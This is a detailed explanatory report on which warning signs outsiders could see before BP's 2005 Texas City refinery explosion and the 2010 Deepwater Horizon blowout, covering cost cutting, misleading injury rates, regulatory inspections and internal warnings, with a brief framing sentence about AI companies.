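# Public warning signs before safety failures at BP, Pacific Gas and Electric, Boeing and Theranos, and their counterparts at AI companies

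## What counts as a public warning sign

A public warning sign is a fact that people outside a firm could see before a failure and that should have made them think the failure was more likely. After a large industrial disaster, investigators often find that somebody inside the firm had expected trouble. Whether outsiders could have expected it too is a separate question that matters to people who live near a refinery, board an aircraft or buy a company's shares. It now also applies to the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which also work under commercial pressure and publish only part of what they know about their own safety.

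Most of the evidence comes from five failures at four firms. On March 23, 2005, explosions and fires at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured another 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The accident killed 11 people, seriously injured 17 and released a reported 4 million barrels of oil and gas, according to the Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Equipment belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric, the utility that serves much of northern and central California, started several of the wildfires of October 2017 and, in November 2018, the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise.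 Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Theranos, a Californian blood-testing start-up, collapsed between October 2015, when the *Wall Street Journal* questioned its technology, and September 2018, when it dissolved. Its investors lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and its patients had received unreliable test results.

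### Public, obtainable and internal

For the official inquiry into Texas City, the Board's staff read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed 370 people. For Deepwater Horizon, they collected almost a million documents, some of them years late because Transocean, the contractor that owned the rig, began to comply with the Board's subpoenas only in 2013. The finished reports contain a warning every few pages, so readers easily forget that almost nobody outside the firms could have read those documents in time. It helps to sort each warning by who had access to it when it could still have made a difference.

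Some facts were already public. BP had three serious accidents at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its investigation in 2003, before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. One lesson, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board later summarised it, was that BP needed separate measures of major-accident risk because injury figures were not a reliable guide to it.

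An obtainable record is a document that outsiders could have got by request, search or purchase, though few did. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, issued a citation, a formal finding of a violation, to the Texas City refinery. Its inspectors alleged that nine relief valves on one unit did not discharge to a safe place, and they listed a closed system with a flare as one acceptable remedy. Thirteen years later, flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack with no flare on a different unit. A persistent outsider could probably have obtained the citation, but would also have found that Amoco, the owner at the time, contested it. OSHA withdrew it in a 1994 settlement under which Amoco stated that the hazards did not exist or that it had corrected them, which made the records a weaker warning in 2004 than they look now.

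Internal records are those that only the firm or its regulator saw until after the failure. The refinery's safety business plan for 2005, dated eight days before the explosion, included the warning that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". No warning in the five cases is blunter, but no one outside BP could use it.

### Timing, match and comparison

A fact counts as a public warning sign if it was visible to the public before the harm, concerned the kind of failure that then happened, and set the firm apart from its peers.

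A public warning sign has to predate the failure, which rules out a surprising amount of the evidence people usually cite. OSHA fined BP over $21 million for more than 300 wilful violations at Texas City, then the largest penalty in the agency's history. People often cite the fine as proof that the refinery was known to be dangerous, but OSHA imposed it after the explosion. In the previous twenty years, during which ten people died there, the agency had collected $77,860 in fines, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Full Board to Weigh Recommendations to OSHA, Oil Industry, BP, and Union* (2007). For Boeing, the public evidence has to be assessed separately before each crash, since the first crash was itself public knowledge before the second.

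A warning sign matches a later failure when both involve the same type of accident. Twenty-three workers died at the Texas City refinery in the thirty years before 2005. Some died in fires and releases, and others in accidents such as a contractor's fall inside a tower in May 2004. Fires and releases are evidence about the risk of an explosion, but the fall is evidence about scaffolding and harnesses, so the combined total would have given an outsider a poor measure of either risk.

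Comparison is the hardest of the three to satisfy from outside the company. A worrying fact that is equally true of every competitor is a reason to think the industry is dangerous, but not to single out one firm. Good comparative data existed for the Texas City refinery. In 2004 the consultancy Solomon, which benchmarks refineries for their owners, ranked it 79th of 82 American refineries for mechanical availability, the share of time that equipment is fit to run. But such rankings go to the refiners, not to people living nearby. OSHA's files were a poor substitute. Between 1995 and 2005, planned inspections of process safety reached only about one in 500 high-hazard facilities a year, so a clean file usually meant that no specialist had inspected the site.

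### Forms of cost pressure

Every firm faces some cost pressure, meaning that pressure to cut spending, meet a deadline or satisfy investors competes with spending on safety. Each form causes harm in a different way.

A budget cut expressed as a flat percentage is the easiest to trace. Shortly after BP took over Amoco in 1999, its chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across the company's refineries. Fixed spending includes trainers, inspectors and spare staff, and a plant can run for years without enough of them before output suffers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced the effects at the Texas City refinery, which went from two control-board operators to one in the area that later exploded, gave that operator a third unit to watch in 2003, and reduced training. The board's investigators concluded that BP's executives had made the cuts without assessing how they would affect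 safety. With such an assessment, BP might have been able to cut the same amount from spending that didn't affect safety.

A rise in maintenance spending can also give outsiders false reassurance. Spending at Texas City rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but a significant part of the increase went on unplanned shutdowns and mechanical failures.

Deadlines act faster, over days or weeks, usually because somebody skips a check or repair. After a $30 million fire at Texas City in March 2004, BP concluded that crews had left safety-critical repairs undone because the maintenance schedule had run out of time. Delay was expensive on the Deepwater Horizon, and the presidential commission on the spill found that officials had made decisions that saved "time and money – but without full appreciation of the associated risks" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*).

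Investor targets affect a plant indirectly, through a required return on capital. In July 2004, managers at Texas City told BP's head of refining that, despite record profits, the site was not earning enough to justify the capital it needed. The site also spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, and the managers adopted a goal of closing that 25% gap. The extra spending looks like waste on an efficiency benchmark, but an engineer might have thought it necessary for running old equipment in poor condition.

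Shortage of cash is a separate problem. A firm that is running out of money may be unable to pay for repairs its managers want. A start-up living on investors' funds, as Theranos was, must also show a working product before the money is gone. BP's Texas City refinery was not short of cash, since it made over $1 billion in 2004, more than any other BP refinery.

Some of these forms are easier for outsiders to see than others. A listed company announces its profit targets and publishes its cash position, but it rarely discloses how a budget cut is divided among its plants, and it keeps the schedule for a particular well or repair internal. A private company such as Theranos does not have to publish accounts.

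The role of cost pressure is disputed even in the case of Texas City. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board held that cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. A BP spokesman replied, in Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, that the company's own inquiry had not identified budget decisions as a critical factor or immediate cause. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), set up by BP at the Board's urging and led by former Secretary of State James Baker, could not conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety, but it did think that resources had not always gone where process safety needed them. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a decade of too little maintenance can make immediate causes more likely, such as a valve that stays shut or a gauge that reads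 wrong, even if nobody intends harm.

### Why injury rates say little about explosions

Personal safety means preventing injuries to individuals from causes such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents, such as fires, explosions and toxic releases, that can kill many people at once. Firms usually measure personal safety by the injury rate, which in the United States is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year.

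Suppose a plant has 500 workers, who together work a million hours a year. In the first year ten of them are hurt, mostly in falls, which is a rate of 2.0 injuries per 200,000 hours worked. Managers install handrails and buy better boots, and after eight years only two people a year are hurt, a rate of 0.4. Over the same eight years, the steel wall of a pressure vessel corrodes from 20 millimetres to 12, the minimum that will hold the pressure. The corrosion injures nobody until the vessel bursts, so the injury rate improves every year while the risk of an explosion grows.

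Handrails prevent falls but do nothing about corrosion, so the risk of a fall can drop while the risk of an explosion rises. Major explosions are also too rare for counting them to help much. If the chance of one at a plant doubles from 1% to 2% a year, the probability of ten years without one falls only from about 90% to about 82%, so a decade without an explosion barely helps distinguish the safer plant from the more dangerous one. Counting past explosions is therefore no better than counting falls for predicting the next explosion.

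The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable, which produced "a false sense of confidence". In July 2004, managers at the Texas City refinery reported their best injury rate ever, and BP's executives decided against intervening there because the rate had improved. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* recounts that, on the day of the Texas City explosion, contract workers had just returned to their trailers from a lunch honouring their injury record; five years later, officials on the Deepwater Horizon were praising the crew for theirs. Bonuses at Texas City made matters worse because they depended heavily on personal safety, and they rose despite three deaths in 2004. AIChE's *When Principles Erode*, a column for chemical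 engineers, states the general rule that metrics "lose their value" when they become targets.

An outsider could have noticed that BP judged safety by injury rates. That sign would have passed the tests of timing and match but failed the test of comparison because, as the panel noted, BP was not the only company to do this. OSHA also aimed its inspections at sites with high injury rates, and so away from plants like the invented one.

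An observer would instead want a leading indicator, a measure that changes before failures do and so could predict them, such as the share of overdue safety work that a plant completes. At Texas City the completion rate for process safety actions fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The manager responsible said that the fall followed BP's decision to drop the measure from its bonus formula. Over the same two years, escapes of material from pipes and vessels rose from 399 to 607 a year. Both measures worsened before the disaster, but both were internal. Afterwards the oil industry adopted a voluntary standard with four tiers of indicators, running from actual accidents to early predictors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board pointed out that only the first two tiers are standardised as rates, which are needed to compare companies. The most predictive measures are therefore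 the hardest for an outsider to use to rank firms, even where firms disclose them.

Safety culture, meaning how an organisation treats safety in practice, including whether staff can report problems and be heard, affects every one of these numbers. BP's databases have no record of three of the eight earlier releases from the vent system that failed in 2005. The refinery's business plan listed as a risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Workers who expect blame report fewer near misses, so a plant where staff are afraid to report can look safer on paper than one where they report openly. Sometimes outsiders can tell the difference only because employees go to a regulator or a journalist.

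### Cases chosen after they failed

All five cases were chosen because they ended badly. They can show how a budget cut led to a missing operator and whether a given sign was visible beforehand, but not how often such signs are false alarms. Measuring that requires a sample that includes firms that had the same signs and did not fail.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found significant problems of process safety culture at all five of BP's American refineries, including tolerance of serious departures from safe practice. Only Texas City had suffered a catastrophe on the scale of its 2005 explosion. Someone who had seen all of the panel's evidence in 2004 would have had good reason to worry about BP, but much less reason to predict which refinery would explode, or when. The panel also started work knowing which refinery had exploded, and people who know an outcome tend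 to judge it more foreseeable than it was.

The practical reason to use such cases anyway is that investigators who can force a company to open its files generally do so only after a disaster. Nobody has published the emails of a refinery that cut its budget by the same 25% and never blew up.

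## BP's Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion

### How the accident happened

The explosion at Texas City began with a familiar job, restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. The tower was 170 feet (52 metres) tall and part of a unit that raised the octane of gasoline. Operators heated a mixture of liquid hydrocarbons so that the lighter part left through the top as vapour and the heavier part collected at the bottom, normally to a depth of about six and a half feet.

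Operators started filling the tower at about 2 a.m. on March 23, 2005, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP American Refinery Explosion Public Meeting* (2007). The tower's level gauge measured only the bottom 10 feet. One high-level alarm sounded and a second failed, and when the operators paused at 3:30 a.m. the liquid was already about 13 feet deep. They resumed pumping shortly before 10 a.m. and lit the furnace that heats the feed, but the valve that should have drained liquid to storage stayed closed. The control board operator believed he had instructions not to send liquid to the storage tanks, which were nearly full. A colleague had relayed that instruction by phone, but nobody had written it in the log.

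Operators pumped liquid into the tower for three hours without draining any. The gauge, calibrated from a data sheet that was probably thirty years out of date, showed a level below nine feet and falling while the true level climbed to 158 feet.

At about 1 p.m. the operators opened the drain valve, which made things worse for a few minutes. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, which began to boil and expand. Liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran 148 feet down to three relief valves, and its weight raised the pressure at the valves from about 21 to about 64 pounds per square inch. The valves opened as they should have, since BP had set them to open at 40 to 42. BP had lowered the limit in 2004 after an inspection found corrosion on the tower.

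The relief valves emptied into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such discharges, with a 113-foot stack open to the air. The drum was too small and had no flare system, which would have held the liquid in a vessel and burned the gas. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) calculated that about 7,600 gallons of liquid, nearly a full tanker truck, shot out of the stack in just under two minutes. The liquid evaporated as it fell, forming a cloud that a diesel pickup idling 25 feet from the drum probably ignited at 1:20 p.m.

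All 15 people who died were contractors in or near office trailers, some of which were 121 feet from the drum. BP had put the trailers there for maintenance work on a different unit. Its own policy called for clearing nonessential people from the area before a start-up, but managers did not do so. The blast destroyed 13 trailers and injured people in others up to 479 feet away, and 43,000 residents had to stay indoors.

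Many of the failures on the day of the explosion were long-standing problems that people outside the refinery had no way of seeing. BP's managers knew that the level gauge was faulty, and a work order dated March 10 put off the repair until after the start-up. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge. Those start-ups ended without an explosion, so operators came to treat high levels as normal and managers did not investigate.

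### What was visible from outside

The best public warning sign was a fire in March 2004, when a furnace pipe ruptured in another unit. The refinery's neighbours knew about it at once because the authorities ordered them to take shelter. It was also a relevant warning because worn equipment had released flammable material. In September 2004, hot water and steam burned three workers who were opening a pipe, and two of them died. Including the contractor's fatal fall in May, the refinery had three serious accidents in about six months. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board classed the fire and the burns as process safety failures.

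In findings on BP's Grangemouth refinery made public in 2003, Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that BP lacked "a strong, consistent overall strategy for major ...". This made the 2004 fire at Texas City more worrying. Someone who knew about both had reason to raise their estimate of the chance of a large accident there, but could not have said by how much, because they had no count of similar fires at other refineries for comparison.

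The federal record was harder to interpret. Over the twenty years before the explosion, OSHA had cited the refinery for three wilful and 82 serious violations and proposed fines of $270,255. Most of the inspections followed an accident, a complaint or a referral, so the number of citations depended partly on how often something had already gone wrong. OSHA made one planned process safety inspection of the site in those years, in 1998, and none in 2004 despite the three deaths. The 1992 citation over relief valves came closest to describing the eventual accident, but OSHA had withdrawn it.

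One figure that did allow comparison with other firms misleadingly made Texas City look like one of the safer refineries. Its rate of recordable injuries was a third of the industry average, but OSHA's formula for the rate leaves out deaths, so it did not include the three deaths in 2004.

In the plan it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency on March 1, 2005, three weeks before the explosion, BP estimated that its worst possible release of hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas, could cause serious harm up to 25 miles away, in an area where 550,000 people lived. The estimate was alarming, but it measured only how bad an accident could be and would have been the same if BP had maintained every valve perfectly.

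In 2002 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, also published a warning about the regulator, OSHA. After investigating a chemical release from a railway tank car in Michigan that had killed three workers, the Board concluded that OSHA did not provide effective oversight of plants with such hazards. It noted that Michigan's state programme had two process safety inspectors for 2,800 facilities. The warning applied equally to every refinery and chemical plant that OSHA oversaw.

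The cost-cutting was only partly visible to outsiders. BP's merger with Amoco was public, but the Board's source for the instruction to cut costs by a quarter was an internal email of July 1999 headed "Message from Site Leadership". Outsiders might more easily have noticed the turnover of managers, since a change of manager at a town's largest employer is hard to hide. The Baker Panel, the review led by James Baker, counted nine plant managers at Texas City since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. Outsiders had little reason to connect this turnover with the risk of an explosion, but consultants whom BP hired in 2004 did link it to safety. They said that they had never seen so many changes of leadership in so short a time, and that these made protecting people very difficult.

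### Fifteen years of decisions about the vent stack

The refinery's owners had known for decades that stacks like this one were dangerous. An Amoco safety standard first issued in 1977 and later adopted by BP barred new ones and required refineries to replace old ones whenever they made major modifications. In 1991 Amoco's planners proposed eliminating the stacks, but in 1992 they decided against separate funding because regulators seemed unlikely to require the change. A broader plan in 1993 would have replaced every stack at the refinery, but Amoco declined to fund the $400 million project. In 1997 Amoco replaced a drum and stack that were about forty years old with similar equipment, still without a flare, and this equipment overflowed in 2005. Managers told investigators that the rule did not apply because the replacement was "in kind", but the standard contained no such exemption.

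BP had two more chances to connect the octane unit to a flare in 2002. Engineers designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether its pipe should be wide enough to serve the octane unit too. A narrower pipe would save $150,000. The refinery's manager kept to the original project and told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". That summer a separate project to cut benzene emissions considered connecting the drum to a flare. The team found that nobody had done the necessary study of the unit's relief valves and budget cuts had delayed it further. As the project's estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers reduced it to what the benzene rules required and cancelled the work on the octane unit.

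BP did not dispute the physical cause of the explosion. Its own investigation, released in December 2005, traced the fuel to liquid overflowing from the drum, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. But BP denied that budget decisions were a critical factor. That denial is hard to sustain for the stack, because the Board judged that a flare system would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe, and cost was the main reason the refinery never fitted one.

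In BP's defence, the industry guidance on relief systems at the time listed 16 causes of excess pressure but did not mention overfilling a vessel with liquid. Engineers who followed it in 2002 might have built a flare system too small for what happened in 2005. The flare system that BP saved money by not building would probably have helped, but it would have been reliable only if someone had also thought of an overfilled tower.

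### Warnings inside BP

In 1999, BP's head of refining told his colleagues that the 25% target for reducing fixed costs was more of a directive than a loose goal. One refinery manager thought the reduction would be unsafe after a decade of cuts and refused to make it in full. Texas City reduced its fixed costs by 23% in a year. Managers there cut fire drills, safety committee meetings, inspection staff and training courses. The refinery's central training staff shrank from 28 people in 1998 to eight in 2004.

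In 2002 a new director found the site's equipment "in complete decline" and commissioned a study. The study found more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001 and raised serious concerns about a major accident. It recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance, mostly for tanks, docks and utilities, because it had not assessed what the process units needed. It proposed a second study to assess those needs, but BP never carried it out. The accidents of March 2004 and March 2005 both happened in process units.

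BP's head of refining asked how the site had got into such a poor state. In October 2002, a second team of analysts blamed a decade of falling maintenance spending. Fixed costs had dropped by 52% between 1992 and 1999, and capital spending by 84% between 1992 and 2000. If the fixed-cost figures are comparable with BP's 23% cut in 1999, costs had already fallen by more than a third under Amoco. BP made its cuts at a refinery that already had little to spare. That same October, the head of refining warned that the business was in "crisis mode" financially and told managers to curb spending.

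In 2003, the part of the refinery that included the octane unit scored below the minimum standard on 22 of 24 maintenance measures. By August 2004, the Texas City refinery accounted for over 90% of that year's process safety losses in BP's refining business. In November 2004, the plant's managers showed supervisors a slide that read "Texas City is not a safe place to work".

The best evidence from the workforce came late that year, when the refinery's manager hired the Telos Group, consultants on safety culture, to find what he called the "brutal facts". They surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors, and reported in January 2005. Employees blamed accidents on understaffing and time pressure, and said managers rewarded production and budget discipline before anything else. Many thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophe.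 The consultants said they had never seen such intense worry about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment.

In the survey, senior people at contracting firms, who knew other plants in the area, also described specific hazards at Texas City that they said those plants did not have. This comparison is stronger evidence than fear alone, since people who work with flammable liquids have reason to be afraid at any refinery. The contractors were the closest to informed outsiders of anyone in the record, although they might have lost work by speaking publicly about a client.

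The managers accepted the findings. On March 17, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager summarised them for all plant supervisors and wrote in the same message that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

In late 2004, after the three deaths, BP's refining executives ordered another cut, setting the refinery a "challenge" to reduce its 2005 budget by 25%. The early proposals cut capital spending, including some for keeping the plant safe to run. The refinery's manager argued that the cut was too deep and won back less than half of it. This second cut probably had little effect on the tower, which overflowed only 82 days into the 2005 budget year. It matters more as evidence of how BP's executives weighed cost against the refinery's recent record. In February 2005 they also saw the Telos findings, in a presentation that asked them to restore $41 million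 of the cuts in the following year's budget.

### The inspectors who did not come

The Board blamed BP first, but it also criticised OSHA. Since 1992 a federal rule had required refineries to analyse their hazards, maintain critical equipment and document their relief systems. Mark Kaszniak, a Board investigator, said the accident would probably not have happened if BP had followed that rule thoroughly. For example, the study of the tower's relief valves was 13 years overdue, and BP could produce no evidence that it had ever been done. An inspector could have found this serious gap by asking for the study.

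After an explosion killed 23 people at a chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, OSHA said it would consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing which sites to inspect. It designed a type of inspection for this purpose, which could last weeks or months. Between 1995 and March 2005, federal inspectors carried out nine planned inspections of this type, none at a refinery. States with their own safety agencies inspected six refineries, but Texas relied on the federal agency.

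Other regulators inspected plants more often. Contra Costa County in California, with five engineers, inspected each high-hazard plant every three years. Britain, whose industry was smaller than America's, had 105 specialist inspectors and visited each site every five years. A refinery under either system would have built up a record that outsiders could read.

### The Baker Panel and the lessons that did not travel

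The Baker Panel grew out of the Board's first urgent recommendation, issued in August 2005, which called for full access to company records and employee interviews. BP paid for the panel. Its 11 members examined the company's refineries in Texas, California, Indiana, Ohio and Washington but did not try to establish the causes of the explosion.

In its January 2007 report, the panel criticised BP as a whole as well as describing problems at each refinery. BP had not given its refineries a common process safety culture, and its directors had not ensured that managers ran an effective safety system. BP had acquired four of the five refineries in mergers in 1999 and 2000, so it may have inherited some of the weaknesses.

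The panel's report is good evidence that BP's problems went beyond Texas City, but much weaker evidence that BP was worse than its competitors. The panel did not visit other companies' refineries, and its members wrote that they were "under no illusion" that such problems were limited to BP.

An incident at another BP refinery supports the first of those conclusions. In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, operators in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up. The tower's outlet valve was closed and a newly installed level gauge had failed. Flames shot out of two furnaces. BP's investigators recommended adding another level indicator to the tower.

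According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, by March 2025 the organisations concerned had dealt with 25 of the Board's 26 recommendations from Texas City. The remaining one, which addressed cost pressure most directly, asked OSHA to require a safety review before a company merges, reorganises, or cuts staff or budgets in ways that could affect process safety. OSHA still had not done so, and the Board rated its response unacceptable.

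In 2022 a release of naphtha, a light and flammable petroleum liquid, caused a fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, a site the Baker Panel had examined. In its 2024 report on the fire, the Chemical Safety Board listed Texas City among the accidents that everyone in the chemical industry should know about. It urged companies to pass on the lessons of past accidents so that failures such as the overflow of process vessels would not recur.

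## BP before the Deepwater Horizon blowout

By April 2010 BP had a much worse public record than it had before the Texas City explosion. Within five years two of its subsidiaries had admitted federal crimes, and OSHA had twice given the company a record fine. The Deepwater Horizon blowout happened in a different division of BP, at a well under a mile of water, drilled from a rig that another firm owned and ran. How much an outsider could have learned about the well from BP's record depends on how the well failed.

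### How the well failed

Oil and gas in deep rock are under enormous pressure. Drillers keep them out of the well with mud, a dense fluid that must be heavy enough to hold them back but not so heavy that it cracks the rock. At BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, mud began leaking into cracks on April 9, 2010, and BP's engineers decided to stop drilling at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,200. The well was stable at that point, according to *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the *Final Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama set up.

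BP then had to seal the well so that the Deepwater Horizon could leave and a smaller, cheaper rig could finish the job. The crew lined the hole with steel pipe, called casing. Halliburton, the cement contractor, pumped cement down the casing and up into the gap around it to keep out the oil and gas. To avoid cracking the rock again, BP limited the amount of cement and the pumping speed, and chose cement that Halliburton lightened with nitrogen bubbles. Such cement seals properly only if the bubbles stay small and separate until it hardens. Halliburton's laboratory found the mixture unstable in two tests in February and again in mid-April. Halliburton then started another test with a longer preparation time, and may have pumped the cement before it had the result.

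The cementers finished at 12:40 a.m. on April 20. They had lost no fluid into the rock. BP took this as proof of success and sent home a team of technicians who had been waiting to check the cement with acoustic instruments.

In the late afternoon the crew ran the one remaining test of the seal at the bottom of the well, lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaked in. If the seal was good, the pressure in the drill pipe would stay at zero once the crew had released it and closed the pipe. They released it three times, and each time it built up again, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch. According to BP's two representatives on the rig, a supervisor from Transocean, the rig's owner, attributed the pressure to the weight of mud pressing on a rubber valve. The crew repeated the test on a second pipe, where the pressure stayed at zero. The two pipes led to the same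 place, so their pressures should have matched. The Commission thought that an untried fluid BP had chosen might have clogged the second pipe. At 8 p.m. BP's representatives, in consultation with the crew, declared the test a success.

The crew then began replacing mud with seawater, which weighs about 60% as much. Oil and gas entered the well. Pressure readings were abnormal from about 9 p.m., but the crew did not try to close the well until mud began spraying onto the rig floor at around 9:40. The first explosion came at 9:49, and the accident killed 11 men. The blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed, should have cut through the drill pipe and sealed the well, but it did not. The Commission, which reported before engineers had finished examining the device, thought that low batteries and faulty valves in its automatic system might explain the failure.

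### The public record from 2005 to 2009

In September 2005, after the Texas City explosion, OSHA fined BP $21 million. In the accompanying settlement, BP agreed to correct the hazards at the refinery by September 2009.

The next warning sign came on March 2, 2006, when a BP employee found a pipeline leak at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, the largest oil field in the United States. According to the Justice Department, about 200,000 gallons of crude oil had spread over two acres, probably over five days. It was the largest spill ever on Alaska's North Slope. A second leak in August released only about 1,000 gallons, but it led to a production shutdown on the eastern side of the field. Loy (2007) reported in *BP fined $20 million for pipeline corrosion* that prosecutors blamed BP for knowingly neglecting corroded pipes and said its managers had ignored "many red flags and warning signs".

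On October 25, 2007, the Justice Department announced settlements with BP over Alaska, Texas City and the manipulation of propane prices. BP paid about $303 million in the propane case. In Alaska, a BP subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour under the Clean Water Act and pay $20 million. For Texas City, BP agreed to pay $50 million and accept probation terms that the department expected to cost another $265 million. BP also admitted that from 1999 until the morning of the explosion it had lacked or ignored several legally required procedures for maintaining equipment and starting it up safely, according to Insurance Journal (2007).

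BP's admission that the failures at Texas City had lasted six years mattered more than the size of the fine. Before 2005, outsiders could find only scattered accidents and citations there, many of them contested.

The most recent and largest sign came on October 30, 2009, less than six months before the blowout, when OSHA proposed penalties of $87,430,000 against BP over the same refinery. According to Claims Journal's *BP Refinery in Texas Hit with Record $87 Million Fine* (2009), about $56.7 million was for 270 hazards that OSHA said BP had failed to correct since 2005, or $210,000 for each. The other $30.7 million was for 439 new wilful violations, at roughly $70,000 each.

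The 270 uncorrected hazards were probably the best evidence available for judging BP as a company. After the explosion, BP had promised to fix specific hazards, and according to OSHA it had not finished after four years. Defects alone or a large fine are weaker evidence, because any old refinery has defects and a large fine may partly reflect a determined regulator.

BP disputed that account. Hananel's *OSHA Issues Record $87M Fine To BP* reported that the company believed it was in "full compliance" with the settlement. BP had already taken the matter to the independent commission that reviews OSHA's decisions. The refinery's manager called its efforts among the most strenuous the industry had seen. In early 2010, an outsider could see a serious allegation and BP's flat denial, but no ruling had settled the dispute.

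The allegation mostly held up, but this was settled only after the blowout, too late to help anyone judge the well's safety. Government lawyers found that OSHA had counted 29 of the uncorrected hazards twice, which reduced that part of the penalty to $50.6 million, according to OSHA (2010). BP agreed in August 2010 to pay all of it. In 2012 BP settled 409 of the 439 other citations for about $13 million, according to OSHA's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations*. OSHA had first proposed well over twice that amount for them.

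### Reasons for confidence in BP and the rig

Tony Hayward became BP's chief executive in May 2007, a few months after the Baker Panel's report, and promised to focus "like a laser" on safe and reliable operations. BP had replaced its leader and acknowledged the problem, so an outsider could reasonably have treated some of the older record as out of date. But the promise was easy to make, and in October 2009 OSHA alleged that BP had left hazards uncorrected through more than two years of Hayward's tenure.

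The rig's crew had gone seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. Executives from BP and Transocean, visiting on April 20 to mark that record, walked into the drilling cabin while the crew was puzzling over the pressure test. At least one visitor could tell there was a "little bit of a problem". The group moved on, and the senior Transocean manager stayed behind to deal with it. As at Texas City, the injury record was accurate but had almost no bearing on the accident.

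The government thought just as highly of the rig. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the revenue and regulated safety. In 2009 it held up the Deepwater Horizon as a model for the industry. Officials told the Associated Press, for an investigation published in May 2010, that the rig had never been on their informal watch list.

### What the inspectors recorded

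The inspection record behind that opinion originally listed six citations in more than eight years. The agency later withdrew one, from March 2007, because the equipment had complied with the rules. The remaining five all dated from 2002 and 2003.

Two of those five citations concerned the blowout preventer. In July 2002 inspectors shut the rig down because the crew had not done required pressure tests on parts of the device. In September they issued a warning because the crew had not recorded problems found while testing it. By the time of the blowout in 2010, these citations were nearly eight years old and no similar one had followed, though in hindsight they seem like clear warnings of the accident. A drilling consultant who reviewed the history for the Associated Press called the shutdown "major" but the overall record strong.

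Inspectors were also visiting less often. MMS policy was to inspect each drilling rig at least once a month. The Deepwater Horizon had 40 inspections in its first 40 months in the Gulf, but only 48 in the 64 months from January 2005. The agency had first counted 26 for the later period and raised the number to 48 when reporters asked about it.

A partial explanation is that 55 inspectors in the Gulf had to cover 90 drilling rigs every month and about 3,500 production platforms every year. If inspectors worked alone, each would make about 83 visits a year. The three reports the agency released, from February 17, March 3 and April 1, 2010, show visits of two hours or less.

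The Associated Press obtained these reports, partly redacted, through a freedom of information request after the accident. An outsider could have requested them in early April and would have found them reassuring. Comparing the rig with others would have been harder, because the accident data on the agency's website were incomplete.

After the blowout, the government sent inspectors to the other deepwater rigs in the Gulf, with orders to look closely at blowout preventers and emergency drills. They inspected 29, according to the Minerals Management Service (MMS, 2010). *Deepwater Rigs Pass Inspections* (Van Ryan, 2010), written for the oil industry's trade association, counted one citation and three warnings and concluded that the rigs were fit for duty. They may have been, but the Deepwater Horizon had also passed its inspection on April 1, so passing did not show that a rig was safe from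 a blowout. Inspectors checked equipment and paperwork, but not whether a contractor's cement was stable or whether a crew could interpret a pressure test. MMS rules did not even require that test.

Unannounced inspections might have found more. *Inspectors Rarely Surprised Oil Rigs* (Gold, 2010) reported that the authorities had made none on the Gulf's roughly 50 deepwater production platforms since 2004, although the law required them periodically.

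### Late, over budget and out of sight

In April 2010 the Macondo well was weeks behind schedule and tens of millions of dollars over budget. BP paid for the rig by the day, so each delay raised the cost. People at BP knew this, and the two companies that shared the cost of the well would at least have seen the bills. The public did not know, because BP reported its profits for the whole group and an overrun on one exploratory well was too small to show up in them.

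It is hard to establish how the delay affected decisions, even with the internal documents. The Commission listed nine choices that increased the risk of a blowout. All nine had a less risky alternative, and seven of the choices saved time. But the Commission could not say whether anyone had knowingly accepted more danger to save money.

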